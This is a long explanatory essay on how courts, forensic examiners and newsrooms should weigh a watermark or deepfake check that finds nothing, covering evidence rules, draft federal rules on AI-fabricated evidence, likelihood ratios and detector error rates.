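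When a witness reports hearing no train whistle, the testimony's value depends on whether the witness was close enough to hear one and was paying attention. The value of a negative watermark check similarly depends on whether a mark would have survived in the file and whether the checker could detect it. Heavy compression can destroy a mark before the file is checked, and a checker that searches only for Google's watermark will not find anyone else's. If the right checker examines an intact file and finds nothing, that is good evidence that the file contains no such mark.

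The witness at the crossing reports hearing no whistle in order to show that no whistle sounded. The woman's lawyer, who argues from a missing watermark that the photograph is genuine, is like someone using that testimony to show that no train came. This works only if trains reliably whistle. Suppose the witness would hear nine whistles in ten. Hearing nothing is then ten times as likely if no whistle sounded as if one did. But if only half of all trains whistle, hearing nothing is just 1.8 times as likely if no train came as if one did. A driver who wanted to pass unnoticed would not whistle at all, so hearing nothing would not help show that he hadn't come.

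### Missing entries and diligent searches

The modern rules on missing records draw the same distinction. Under Rule 803(7), a party may use the absence of an entry in business records to prove that something did not happen. If a warehouse logs every delivery, a gap in the log for 3 May is evidence that nothing arrived that day. The business must have regularly recorded matters of that kind, and the court excludes the evidence if the opponent shows that the source of the information or other circumstances make it untrustworthy.

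Under Rule 803(10), a party may offer testimony, or a certificate, that a diligent search found no public record. This is enough to prove that no record exists. To prove that an event did not happen, the party must also show that a public office regularly kept records of such events. In criminal cases, a prosecutor who wants to use a certificate must give notice, and the defendant can object and insist on a live witness.

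These rules apply to a negative check only by analogy. They are exceptions to the ban on hearsay, which concerns statements by people, and the Advisory Committee thinks the ban probably does not cover AI output, because nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The drafters of Rule 803(7) doubted that a missing entry was hearsay, and wrote the exception to settle the question in favour of admission. A printout that failed the conditions would therefore not automatically be inadmissible. The conditions still describe when a missing record is useful evidence, and a typical negative check does badly on all of them.

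| Condition | An ordinary record | A negative check |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody regularly records events of this kind | A clerk logs every delivery | Many generators add no mark, and a forger can pick one of them |
| The circumstances are trustworthy | The clerk has no reason to leave a delivery out | The suspected forger held the file and could have removed the mark |
| The search was diligent | An official searches the whole register under the right name | One checker may read only one company's marks |

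Regular record-keeping is the hardest condition to meet. Even a law that required every company to mark its generators' output would not meet it, because a forger could still use any available generator that adds no mark, just as a smuggler can unload at a warehouse that keeps no log.

A search that lacks diligence is easier to fix. In *United States v. Yakobov* (1983), a federal appeals court rejected a certificate stating that a man had no firearms licence, because officials had searched under misspelled versions of his name. Running a ChatGPT image through a tool that recognises only Google's marks is a similar mistake. A party could do better by running every available checker on the earliest copy of the file and noting which makers' marks each one can read. That would be a respectable search for a mark, but it would not solve the problem of regularity.

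Some searches come much closer to meeting the conditions. If an Adobe employee testified that a search of the company's Firefly fingerprints had found no match for the roof photograph, Rule 803(7) might apply directly, because Adobe records the fingerprints in the ordinary course of business and a forger cannot edit them. If Adobe had not deleted the fingerprints for the period in question, and an altered copy would still have matched, the testimony would be good evidence that Firefly did not make the picture, but it would not be evidence about any other generator.

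A missing authenticity credential could also count as evidence in a closed system. Suppose a police force's body cameras sign every recording, and an officer produces an unsigned clip said to come from one of them. The force regularly makes these signatures, so the missing one counts against the clip unless someone can explain how it was lost. A missing signature on a video from a bystander's old phone means almost nothing, because that phone never signed anything.

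## Who must prove what when a deepfake is alleged

Courts can easily admit an unsigned video from a bystander's phone, but the opposing side can easily call it a deepfake. Since 2023 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been considering whether the usual low threshold for admitting evidence is enough now that anyone can make a convincing fake. Its draft Rule 901(c) would divide the burden of proof between the two sides. The committee has not formally proposed the rule, but a judge on New York's highest court has already quoted it in a dissent.

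### The two showings in draft Rule 901(c)

The May 2026 text from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules applies when a party opposing an item of evidence claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of it. The opponent must first present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". If it does, the judge may admit the item only if the proponent shows that it is more likely than not authentic. If the opponent fails, the judge makes no inquiry into fabrication, and the ordinary rule applies.

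The opponent must show that a reasonable person could find that AI fabricated the item, but the judge need not believe that it was fabricated. The proponent must persuade the judge that the item is probably genuine. A judge could therefore decide that a challenge to a video deserves an inquiry, conclude that the video is probably real, and let the jury see it.

The committee's draft note explains that the burden starts with the opponent because an unsupported allegation of a deepfake could otherwise put the proponent of any recording to the expense of defending it. The note justifies the higher standard that the proponent must then meet on two grounds: any member of the public can now make a deepfake cheaply, and jurors find deepfakes harder to detect. A witness who recognises a voice or a room would ordinarily satisfy the existing rule but not the proponent's burden under the draft, because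 someone who knows the voice or room well can sincerely vouch for a fake. The opponent would also have to give notice before trial, unless the court excused it.

The draft covers only generative AI. The law professor Rebecca Delfino persuaded the committee to use that term, arguing that "artificial intelligence" alone would expose ordinary material, such as security footage sharpened by software, to needless challenges. So the draft would not help an insurer who thinks a claimant pried off her own shingles, or a party who suspects that a recording was spliced with ordinary editing software. The committee has since asked for advice on whether to cover all AI.

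### Why the committee held the draft back

Several members wanted to know how often deepfake disputes arise before proposing anything. At the November 2025 meeting, the chair, Judge Jesse Furman, suggested a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research arm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues*. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that 931 judges replied, 45% of those asked. Fifteen of them had seen a litigant challenge audiovisual evidence as a deepfake, and ten of those had seen only one such challenge in 2024 and 2025.

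The survey counted challenges, which are a poor guide to the number of fakes because a judge usually learns of a fake only when somebody exposes it. In *United States v. Hernandez*, a case the Center's researchers traced, a confidential informant gave federal prosecutors fabricated audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. The fabrication came to light only at the informant's sentencing.

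Most judges already favor an approach like the draft's. Among those who had never faced a deepfake challenge, 82% would require some initial showing from the challenger. The 679 judges who described that showing disagreed about how demanding it should be. About 42% wanted at least minimal evidence, such as an affidavit or a technical sign of inauthenticity, and 35% would accept a reasonable argument made in good faith. The latter group would apparently open an inquiry on less than the draft requires.

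Of the judges with no experience of a challenge, 55% favoured amending the rules, compared with five of the fifteen who had experience of one. Esquire Solutions interprets this as caution among judges who know the problem first-hand, but fifteen judges are too few to show much. If they had held the same views as their colleagues, chance alone would still produce five or fewer supporters about one time in thirteen.

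In May 2026 the committee decided against an amendment for now, citing the survey and the small number of reported cases, but kept the draft ready in case that changed. In a memorandum to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), Capra, the committee's reporter, had set out a case for publishing the draft sooner, collecting comments for a year and withdrawing it if few deepfakes appeared. Even on that schedule, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028. If the committee first approves the draft for comment in spring 2027, the earliest date on the same timetable would be December 2029.

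The committee also wanted to hear from technologists in the autumn. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could cause problems for the courts, and that OpenAI said judges may have no reliable way to spot them. A lawyer who offers an empty result from OpenAI's own checker as proof that a video is genuine should expect the other side to cite OpenAI's warning.

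### A stripped video in a housing dispute

Suppose a state adopts the draft, and a landlord there sues to evict a tenant. He offers a video that shows her smashing the kitchen with a hammer. He made it with a commercial generator that adds a watermark and signed metadata, and then removed both. The tenant swears that she never damaged the kitchen and gives notice that she will challenge the video as a deepfake.

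If the watermark had survived, the tenant could have made her showing by uploading the video once. At the rates used earlier, finding a watermark is 225 times more likely if the video is fake than if it is real, so a juror who began 5% sure that the video was fake should end up 92% sure. Without the watermark, the tenant needs other evidence that is more than 19 times as likely if the video is fake as if it is real to bring the same juror past 50%.

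Asking a chatbot is unlikely to settle whether a video without a watermark is authentic. NewsGuard used a free tool to strip the visible logo from 20 videos made with OpenAI's Sora, then asked three chatbots about them. ChatGPT failed to identify the stripped videos as AI-made 92.5% of the time, compared with 7.5% when the logo was in place.

The tenant still has her sworn denial, and perhaps proof that she was at work that day. Under the draft note, a broad claim of "deepfake" is not enough, but the note leaves open whether a sworn denial from the person in the video is. If it is, almost anyone filmed doing something damaging could force an inquiry by swearing that it never happened, but if it isn't, a careful forger can defeat an honest tenant by deleting the only technical evidence she might have found. The better reading is probably that a specific denial should be enough if something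 outside the video supports it. Many of the surveyed judges would accept that, and one gave the example of a person pictured in a place they had never visited.

The alibi is evidence that the scene never took place, but the draft requires evidence that generative AI fabricated the video. A watermark would show both that the video is synthetic and how it was made. A judge could reasonably infer from the alibi that AI was used, since few landlords could stage or splice such a scene by older means, but the tenant would be relying on the judge to do so.

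The landlord may respond with a printout showing that a checker found no watermark. This should not defeat the tenant's showing. The question at that stage is whether a reasonable person could find that the video was fabricated, and the printout does not make that finding unreasonable, because any fake with its watermark removed would produce the same result. The video's lack of an authenticity credential helps the tenant only if the landlord claims to have used a device that signs its videos.

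Once the tenant has made her showing, the printout becomes more tempting to the landlord. His own testimony that he filmed the scene will ordinarily not be enough, and the check costs him nothing. Suppose the judge has weighed everything else and thinks it 45% likely that the video is authentic. The effect of the printout depends heavily on which likelihood ratio the judge applies:

| What the judge assumes about fakes of this kind | Likelihood ratio | Chance the video is authentic |
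|---|---|---|
| Whoever made the fake avoided or removed marks | 1.05 at most | 46% |
| Half the makers are careless, and the checker catches half of their fakes | 1.35 | 53% |
| The best estimate for one company's checker across all fakes | 1.8 | 60% |

The judge should begin with the top row, because if this video is fake, somebody made it to win a lawsuit, and the tenant has by this stage produced evidence of that. At a likelihood ratio of 1.05, the printout can change the ruling only if the judge was already at least 48.8% sure that the video was genuine.

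The middle row is plausible because some litigants who fabricate evidence are careless. But if the landlord wants the missing mark to count in his favor, he should have to give the judge reason to think that a fake from him would have carried one, using evidence about his skills and the tools available to him. If he really filmed the scene, the phone is much better evidence, with the original recording stored among the other files from that day. If the committee's separate draft on AI output, Rule 707, became law, he might also have to prove that the checker is reliable.

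### What has decided real cases

In the decisions in Capra's memorandum, courts relied on witnesses, the files themselves and how the recordings looked. None of the decisions depended on a missing watermark or credential as a sign that an item was genuine or fake.

| Case | Disputed evidence | What decided it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State v. Amyda* (Iowa Court of Appeals, 2026) | Video of sexual abuse | Circumstantial proof, and no evidence behind the deepfake claim | Admission upheld |
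| *Matter of M.S.* (New York Court of Appeals, 2026) | Videos that appeared to show child sexual abuse | Matching details of the home were not enough | Not authenticated |
| *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (California, 2025) | Video testimony and an altered picture | Visible flaws, and comparison with a genuine video | Lawsuit dismissed |
| *DeMissie v. Ford* (federal court, Nevada, 2026) | Police and casino footage | Declarations that the files were in raw form, an expert's report and the judge's own viewing | Challenge rejected |
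| *Burnley v. Valentin* (federal court, Virginia, 2026) | Recorded phone call | A witness who knew the speaker's voice | Authenticated |

*Amyda* comes closest to inferring authenticity from silence. The court noted that nothing about the video gave "even the slightest hint that it is an artificial creation". Relying on the absence of flaws has the same weakness as relying on the absence of a watermark, because a good fake has few visible flaws. The remark did little harm here, because the defendant had pointed to no evidence of fabrication and the victim's side had independent proof. It would be a poor reason to admit a video against a challenger who had an alibi.

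In *Mendones*, a housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted video of a supposed witness who spoke in a monotone, with mouth movements that did not match the words. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared it with a genuine video of the same person and concluded that generative AI had produced it. One video also carried a false provenance signal, since its metadata named an iPhone 6 as the camera although the plaintiffs' account required an iPhone 15 or newer. Had the plaintiffs deleted the metadata, the judge would have lost that clue, though the robotic delivery would have remained. The court remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that it lacked the time, money and expertise to examine them. Capra thinks the exhibit is among the worst deepfakes ever made, so we can learn little from the case about how a court would handle a good one.

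*Amyda* and *M.S.* show how widely courts can differ. In Iowa, circumstantial details helped authenticate the video, and an unsupported claim of fabrication did not count against it. In New York, four of seven judges held that it was not enough for the videos to match the real home, because people who fabricate videos usually start from real footage of real places. They also pointed to the technical skills of a person who had possession of the videos. Judge Singas, dissenting, argued that this would oblige parties to hire an expert whenever an opponent alleged a deepfake, and preferred the federal draft. Judge Troutman, also dissenting, asked how a party could disprove an accusation unsupported by evidence.

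The majority is right to worry about real backgrounds, since generators can work from a photograph of a room. But a party who must rebut a suspicion without being told what would suffice has a strong incentive to offer a check that found no watermark, and a court that accepted it would replace decent circumstantial evidence with weaker evidence.

*DeMissie* was a better model because the evidence addressed the recordings' history. The plaintiff argued that a 2.44-second jolt in casino footage proved tampering, and the police and the casino's owner answered with sworn statements about how they had stored and produced the files. In *Burnley*, by contrast, the court accepted a witness familiar with the defendant's voice. Capra objects that voice clones fool people who know the voice. The draft rule would have required more if the defendant had first produced evidence of cloning.

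### Whether courts need a new rule

The disagreement over reform is largely about whether judges should wait for more cases like these. Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford legal scholar who worries that jurors will distrust unsigned images, thinks the existing rules suffice. In Starling Lab's account of her talk, she points out that courts dealt with faked double exposures in the 1860s and later adapted to Photoshop. Lawyers who knowingly offer false evidence risk their licences, and she knows of none who has done so with a deepfake. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* also reports no confirmed case. The risk to lawyers' licences protects courts less in housing disputes, where many people appear without a lawyer, and a client can also deceive the lawyer.

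Pfefferkorn also argues that judges can tighten the existing rules by interpretation, for example by letting witnesses authenticate a recording only if they were at the scene. That would have excluded the voice witness in *Burnley*, assuming the witness was not on the call. It would not stop the landlord, because he will testify that he was in the kitchen.

Edward Cheng, a law professor whose essay Capra quotes at length, expects the problem to correct itself. He thinks that if fakes become common, jurors will stop trusting recordings on their own and will ask who is vouching for them. If phone makers build in cryptographic signatures, he expects recordings to keep some value of their own. Capra replies that jurors will be fooled for a long time before they adjust, and that general distrust of video would count against genuine recordings as well as fake ones. The label experiments support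 his first point. If jurors reacted to a missing mark as the participants did to a missing label, they might trust a fake more because it was unmarked.

Those who want reform differ over what the judge should decide. Delfino would have judges, not juries, rule on authenticity, and she was among the critics of the committee's caution in 2024 (Law360, *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*). The former federal judge Paul Grimm and the computer scientist and lawyer Maura Grossman propose a rule closer to the draft. Once a challenger shows that a jury could reasonably find that AI fabricated or altered an item, their rule would admit it only if the proponent shows that its probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect on the challenger, according to *The End of Reality?* (2025), an article from NAPCO, an association of court leaders.

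The two tests can give different answers in the eviction case. Under the committee's draft, a judge who is 55% sure that the video is genuine must find that the proponent has made the required showing. Under Grimm and Grossman's rule, the same judge could still exclude the video because a vivid fake would do the tenant so much damage. Their test accounts for the stakes better, but its rulings are harder to predict and to appeal. A missing watermark should count for little under either test.

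Capra's strongest argument for the draft is that a credible deepfake allegation has little effect on admissibility today. If the tenant produces her alibi and the landlord swears that he filmed the scene, the video still goes to the jury under the existing standard. Capra believes judges will be better than jurors at catching fakes because they see many cases. There is no evidence that they are better at it by eye, but they can order the landlord to hand over his phone, and they can hear the argument about the printout without a jury present. These powers seem a sufficient reason to adopt the higher standard, even if deepfakes are rare. The draft note would be more useful if it dealt with provenance signals, which it doesn't mention.

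The survey's critics and supporters agree that more people are calling real evidence fake. *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that lawyers in Canada also expect more deepfake evidence and more false claims that evidence is a deepfake. The draft first requires the challenger to produce evidence, which is meant to address those false claims, and some courts, including Iowa's, already apply a similar requirement.

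No version of the rule would help when nobody is present to object. Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice, record a threat and get a restraining order against him, and that a judge would sign one every time. Judges often grant such orders at first without hearing from the other side. In *Hernandez*, the informant's fabricated evidence likewise led to an indictment before the accused could contest it. The judge or prosecutor therefore has to question the evidence. A guide from the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute suggests asking where it came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it and what corroborates it. Finding no watermark or credential helps slightly in judging whether anyone altered a recording with AI, but doesn't help answer the other three questions.

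## What a forensic expert can say after finding nothing

Suppose the landlord in the eviction case, who now has to show that his video is probably genuine, hires a forensic examiner. She runs the file through a watermark detector, looks for signs of editing, and finds nothing. Her report could then make any of four statements that sound alike but need very different evidence.

| Statement | Evidence that supports it | How a fake could still fit |
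|---|---|---|
| "No watermark was detected" | The detector's name, version and output, and a list of the makers whose marks it reads | Its generator added no mark, or somebody removed the mark |
| "No trace of manipulation was found" | A list of the tests, and figures for how often each one catches manipulation in files of this kind | It has none of the traces that the tests look for |
| "The item is consistent with an unaltered recording" | A comparison with recordings from the claimed device | It may share the features that the examiner compared |
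| "The item is authentic" | All of the above, plus evidence from outside the file about who recorded what, when and where | No fake fits, so the file alone rarely supports this statement |

The results from a watermark checker can mix findings with interpretation. On 7 October 2026 Google opened SynthID.com, a public site that detects watermarks from AI tools made by Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) describes uploading a fake picture of two politicians that Gizmodo had made with Grok. The site displayed the message "SynthID was not detected" and a statement that the picture was "unlikely" to come from a SynthID partner's AI. Both statements were correct, but the picture was still fake. The second statement would have been wrong for a ChatGPT image whose watermark somebody had removed. "Unlikely" is an estimate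 that depends on how often people remove watermarks, and an examiner who copies it into her report has to defend it.

Finding no trace of manipulation does not prove that media is authentic, because some manipulation may leave no trace an expert can detect. According to Police Professional's *Reshaping digital forensics*, AI tools can now recreate or remove the compression patterns, sensor noise and camera metadata that examiners have relied on. A video that a model generated from scratch may also contain no edits to find. *Digital Image Authentication*, a page advertising forensic services, claims that "editing software always leaves traces" and that an expert can find them, which assumes a detection rate of 100% for every kind of edit.

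"Consistent with an unaltered recording" means that a genuine recording could well look like this, but a likelihood ratio also depends on how often a fake would. Suppose the examiner notes that the video's compression matches WhatsApp's. If 95% of genuine videos sent over WhatsApp have that feature, and so do 95% of fakes sent the same way, the ratio is 1. If she instead finds a feature that 99% of the phone's original recordings have and only 2% of fakes do, the ratio is about 50, yet she could describe either result with the same phrase.

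"Authentic" has several meanings. According to Forensic Magazine's *A Real Evidence Lead or a Deepfake Fraud?*, a court asking whether a video is authentic may want to know whether anyone has changed it since a party submitted it, whether it accurately shows what it purports to show, whether it is an original or a copy, or whether it has signs of tampering. The word also has a legal meaning, because Rule 901 lets a party authenticate an exhibit with quite modest proof. A juror who hears an expert call a video authentic will probably take the word in its strongest sense.

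### How examiners work without provenance marks

Examiners often start with the file's structure. A video file stores its pictures, sound and settings in nested blocks, and phones and editing programs order and label those blocks in their own ways. The examiner records test clips on the same model of phone, with the same software version, and compares them with the disputed file. If the blocks match the pattern of an editing program, that would contradict the landlord's claim that the file came straight from his phone. Messaging apps also rewrite the blocks, so an examiner can learn little from a copy sent through one about what happened to the file earlier.

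The camera sensor offers another test. Tiny manufacturing differences make some pixels slightly more sensitive to light than others. The examiner films an evenly lit surface with the landlord's phone, subtracts a smoothed version of each frame to leave the noise, and estimates the sensor's pattern K at each pixel:

K = Σ WᵢIᵢ / Σ Iᵢ²

Here Iᵢ is the pixel's brightness in frame i and Wᵢ is the noise left over. She then checks whether the noise in the disputed video correlates with the pattern that K predicts. A strong match is good evidence that this phone's sensor captured the frames, but a weak match is ambiguous because compression and video stabilization software both disturb the pattern.

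Even a strong match between a video and a phone doesn't show that the scene took place. The landlord could play a fake on a good screen and film it with his phone, and the recording would have the right file structure and sensor noise for that phone. The examiner would have to look for signs of the screen, such as flicker or a faint grid.

The phone may hold better evidence than the file. If the landlord filmed the scene, the original should be stored with that day's other recordings, perhaps with a thumbnail and a cloud backup from the same day. Custody records then connect the original with the copy in court. Forensic Magazine describes a case where a lawyer received a file by AirDrop and forwarded it by text message to a defence lawyer who had no Apple device. The two sides worked from different copies, and nobody realised until the case was in deliberation. An examiner given the texted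 copy could have reported that metadata was missing when the other copy still had it.

Records of this kind establish integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the file since a certain moment. SWGIT's *Best Practices for Maintaining the Integrity of Digital Images and Digital Video* distinguishes this from authentication, giving the example that a person who was at the scene could authenticate a picture of a gun on a table. The landlord's fake would also have integrity, as long as nobody changed it after he made it.

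Capra has proposed eight facts that could support a deepfake challenge, most of which an examiner could investigate. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, they include missing or anomalous metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in custody, and the absence of the native file when a party offers a copy. Missing metadata needs a qualification, because ordinary sharing removes it from genuine videos too. A missing original needs much more explanation when, for example, a landlord claims to have filmed the scene last month.

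### What professional guidance implies about a negative finding

The Scientific Working Group on Imaging Technology (SWGIT) wrote guidance for American forensic photographers until May 2015. Its *Best Practices for Image Authentication* describes the task as judging whether an image accurately represents the original data "by some defined criteria". By that definition, a negative finding is incomplete until the examiner names the criteria. Another examiner cannot repeat the work behind "I found no manipulation" without a list of the tests, settings and software versions used.

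The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) publishes its current guidance on authenticating images in *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025). SWGDE develops its documents by consensus among experts and disclaims any warranty for them. An expert who testifies that she followed SWGDE's practices has therefore described her procedure, but she still has to show how often it misses a fake.

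### How often detectors miss fakes

Some examiners also use deepfake detectors, which look for traces of synthesis. These detectors do much worse on real-world material than on the collections researchers usually use to test them. In 2025 Nuria Chandra and colleagues published Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test set of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that they gathered in 2024 from social media and from users of a detection service. They measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

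The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier test sets. A drop that large would leave a nearly perfect detector doing little better than chance. Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as human forensic analysts.

Those results are two years old, and both fakes and detectors have changed since. *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025* (van Lierop, Najdenkoska and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 400 studies and describes generators that have become more realistic, more consistent and easier to control. Guidelines from the American standards agency NIST therefore call for examiners to revalidate their tools periodically against new threats and after every software update. An error rate measured on last year's version may not apply to the version the landlord's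 examiner ran.

AUC is also the wrong figure for a witness to quote about one file, because it averages over every possible cut-off. The examiner used a single cut-off and needs the share of fakes that fall below it. If a detector misses 40% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine videos, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25. That would raise a judge's probability that the video is genuine from 45% to about 65%. If the detector missed 80% of fakes, the ratio would be 1.125 and the probability would rise to only 48%.

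Watermark checkers also miss some images. Novak cites a Reuters investigation which found that Meta's detector sometimes fails to flag images from Meta's own tools. Chatbots pose a different risk, because they may add unsupported details to a correct answer. Gemini correctly told Gizmodo that a picture with the McDonald's mascot Grimace in it was artificial, but also said it was based on a genuine photograph, giving a date and a golf course. Gizmodo could not find that photograph.

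### Rule 702 and the error rate that matters

Rule 702 governs expert testimony in federal courts. Since December 2023, its text has required the party offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data and comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules added the standard of proof because many courts had been leaving these conditions for the jury to weigh.

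The amendment also changed the last condition, which used to require that the expert had reliably applied the methods and now concerns the opinion itself. An examiner who runs a detector correctly can still fail this condition if she claims more than the result supports. The official note to the amendment says that judges should, where possible, receive an estimate of a forensic method's error rate.

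In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors that help a judge assess whether expert testimony is reliable. A report of the detector's output meets them much better than a conclusion about the video does. The table assumes that the detector is proprietary and that nobody outside the company knows its miss rate on files from which someone has tried to strip the watermark.

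| *Daubert* factor | "The detector reported no watermark" | "AI did not make this video" |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone test the claim, and has anyone done so? | Yes, by running the same version on the same file | Nobody has published a test on stripped files |
| Have other experts reviewed the method? | Perhaps, if the maker has published it | They would have to review the inference, too |
| Is there a known or potential error rate? | Yes, for repeat runs on a file | No, the rate that matters is unknown |
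| Do standards control how people use it? | Yes, if the threshold is fixed | No agreed list sets out which makers' marks to search for |
| Do experts in the field generally accept it? | Probably | Unlikely, since OpenAI itself warns against the conclusion |

The maker may advertise a rate of one false alarm in a thousand. That rate applies to genuine files, so it supports the detector's result when it finds a mark. To weigh an empty result, the court needs m, the share of marked fakes that the detector misses. When a genuine file is compared with a fake that once had a readable mark, an empty result has a likelihood ratio of 0.999 / m in favor of the genuine file. The ratio is about 100 if the detector misses 1% of these fakes, 2 if it misses half, and 1 if it misses nearly all. An expert who doesn't know m for stripped files cannot tell the judge which ratio applies to the landlord's video.

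Even a laboratory figure for m would be too favourable to the landlord, because a forger with access to a public checker can submit only a version that passes, and m is 1 for those fakes.

Because the landlord bears the burden under Rule 702, an unknown error rate should count against his expert's conclusion. Secrecy about how the detector works makes his position worse. *86% fake*, an article by the law firm Kennedys, gives the example of a proprietary deepfake detector that produces a confidence score with no audit trail, which an opponent could challenge under the rule. The detector's maker may have the missing figure. Brinsa notes that the work of Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, has included assessing how well Meta's watermarks survive ordinary handling and how much detection worsens under attack. Either side could ask the maker for similar data.

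### Certificates and printouts without an expert

The landlord could try to avoid Rule 702 by offering the printout without the examiner. He could then try to authenticate it under Rule 901(b)(9), which covers processes that produce accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, found only 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that dealt with authentication under this rule. The party offering the evidence had used the rule in only two of them.

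Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify such output in writing instead of testifying. Rule 902(14) does the same for data copied from a device, usually verified by a matching hash. With these certificates the landlord could show that the printout came from the detector and that the video in court matches the one on his phone. Neither fact proves the video is genuine, because a fake stored on his phone would also produce a matching hash.

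Courts have already rejected inadequate certificates. The *Texas Law Review* essay describes a New York case in which a federal judge refused to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages automatically because the government's certificate did not establish the information's origins or reliability. A federal court in Mississippi similarly found that certificates for tracking data from a UPS truck did not address the system's accuracy. A certificate stating only that someone ran a watermark detector would also fail to establish that the detector is reliable.

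Draft Rule 707 would close this route for AI output. A party offering such output without an expert would have to meet conditions like those of Rule 702 if the output would count as expert opinion coming from a witness. The current text ordinarily requires an expert to explain the system, but allows other proof in "exceptional circumstances". The draft note suggests using validation tests and studies that show a low error rate, and considering whether the tests resembled the case at hand. Tests on cropped and compressed files don't much resemble a dispute about deliberate removal.

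The draft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives people set. A neural network that scores a file for a watermark seems to fit this definition. Software that recomputes a hash and compares it with a signed record probably doesn't, so if a printout reports both checks, the rule might cover only the watermark score.

No court applies Rule 707 yet. The committee published a first version in August 2025, rewrote it in May 2026 after public comments, and held back the new text until technologists had reviewed it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version was more than three years from taking effect. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

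Grossman and Grimm (2025) distinguish two kinds of dispute, and a negative check can involve both. When both sides accept that AI produced something, they dispute its reliability. When one side calls an item real and the other calls it fabricated, they dispute its authenticity. The detector's output raises the first question and the landlord's video raises the second, so a judge who finds the detector reliable has not yet decided whether the video is authentic.

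### Two sentences for an expert report

An unsound report might read: "My examination with an industry-standard detector found no evidence of AI generation, and I conclude to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty that the video is authentic."

A sound report of the same check might read: "SynthID.com, which reads watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao tools, found none in the copy I received. I know of no measurement of how often it misses a watermark that someone has tried to remove, so this result does not help me decide whether the recording is genuine."

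The unsound sentence hides the name and reach of the detector, and turns its silence into a conclusion about the scene. The tenant's lawyer could expose this by asking:

- Which companies' watermarks can this detector read?
- What would it report for a video from a generator that adds no watermark?
- How often does it miss a watermark that someone has tried to remove, and who measured that?
- Could my client's landlord have run a public checker on this video before he gave it to you?
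- If he had made the video with AI and removed the watermark, what result would you have expected?
- Did you examine his phone, or ask to?
- Which of your tests could have shown that the scene never took place?

The question about the expected result is the most damaging. An honest examiner has to answer that she would have expected the same empty result either way, so it can't show whether the landlord's or the tenant's account is true. The lawyer can also cite a statement from the industry. Brinsa reports that at an evidence committee panel on 15 October 2026, OpenAI's policy counsel Shira Anderson said that there is no universal way to verify content because each company runs its own watermarks, and that such systems will never be completely reliable.

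It would be better to ask these questions before the jury hears the word "authentic". *Deepfakes in Court* (2025) recommends holding an evidentiary hearing well before trial. Both sides would argue over the disputed item, and the judge would weigh its value against the harm it would do if it were fake. At such a hearing, the judge could also limit the examiner's testimony to what the result supports, or exclude the result altogether.

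### Likelihood ratios without measured inputs

An examiner might object that she can't use likelihood ratios because nobody has the inputs they need. No one knows what share of fabricated eviction videos come from generators that add watermarks, or how many forgers strip the watermarks. A separate SWGDE document on the admissibility of image examinations notes that statistical methods and models have constraints. A ratio built from guesses might also impress jurors more than it should, because a figure like 1.8 looks like a measurement.

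An examiner has good reason to keep invented figures out of a report, but leaving them out does not remove the assumptions. Anyone who concludes that media is authentic because no mark was found has assumed that nearly every fake would have shown one, and the formula only makes that assumption explicit.

An examiner can often set an upper limit on the likelihood ratio in favor of authenticity without knowing every input. If at most half of the relevant fakes ever had a mark this detector can read, the ratio cannot exceed 2, however good the detector is. A ratio of 10 would require a share of at least 90%, so an examiner should not report one unless she can defend that figure.

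The hardest input is which fakes count as relevant, because that depends on the landlord's skills and motives, which are outside her expertise. She can leave that choice to the judge or jury by making her opinion conditional. If the video came from a generator whose marks the detector reads and nobody tried to remove them, the detector would probably have found one. If somebody did try to remove them, she doesn't know what the detector would have found. Evidence about the landlord's skills, his software and what he did with the file can help the court decide which condition applies.

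## Newsrooms and unmarked footage

An editor who wants to use a stranger's video may have an hour to check it and a copy that has already passed through several apps, whereas a forensic examiner may have weeks and a court order for the phone that recorded it. News organisations have therefore developed ways of verifying footage that work on unmarked files, and they have only recently added watermark checks.

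### How a desk checks a stranger's video

Suppose a man posts a 20-second video of a road bridge collapsing in a flood, and a newsroom wants to broadcast it. Someone on the desk saves the post at once in case he deletes it. Poynter (2026), an American journalism institute, advises downloading the file rather than recording the screen, because screen recording lowers the quality and loses the metadata. The desk then asks the man whether he filmed the video, where he stood and whether he can send the original from his phone. The French news agency AFP says in *How we work* that its fact-checkers try to obtain the original files of suspect images and to speak to the photographer or subject. They also need at least two independent sources for the central claim of a fact-check.

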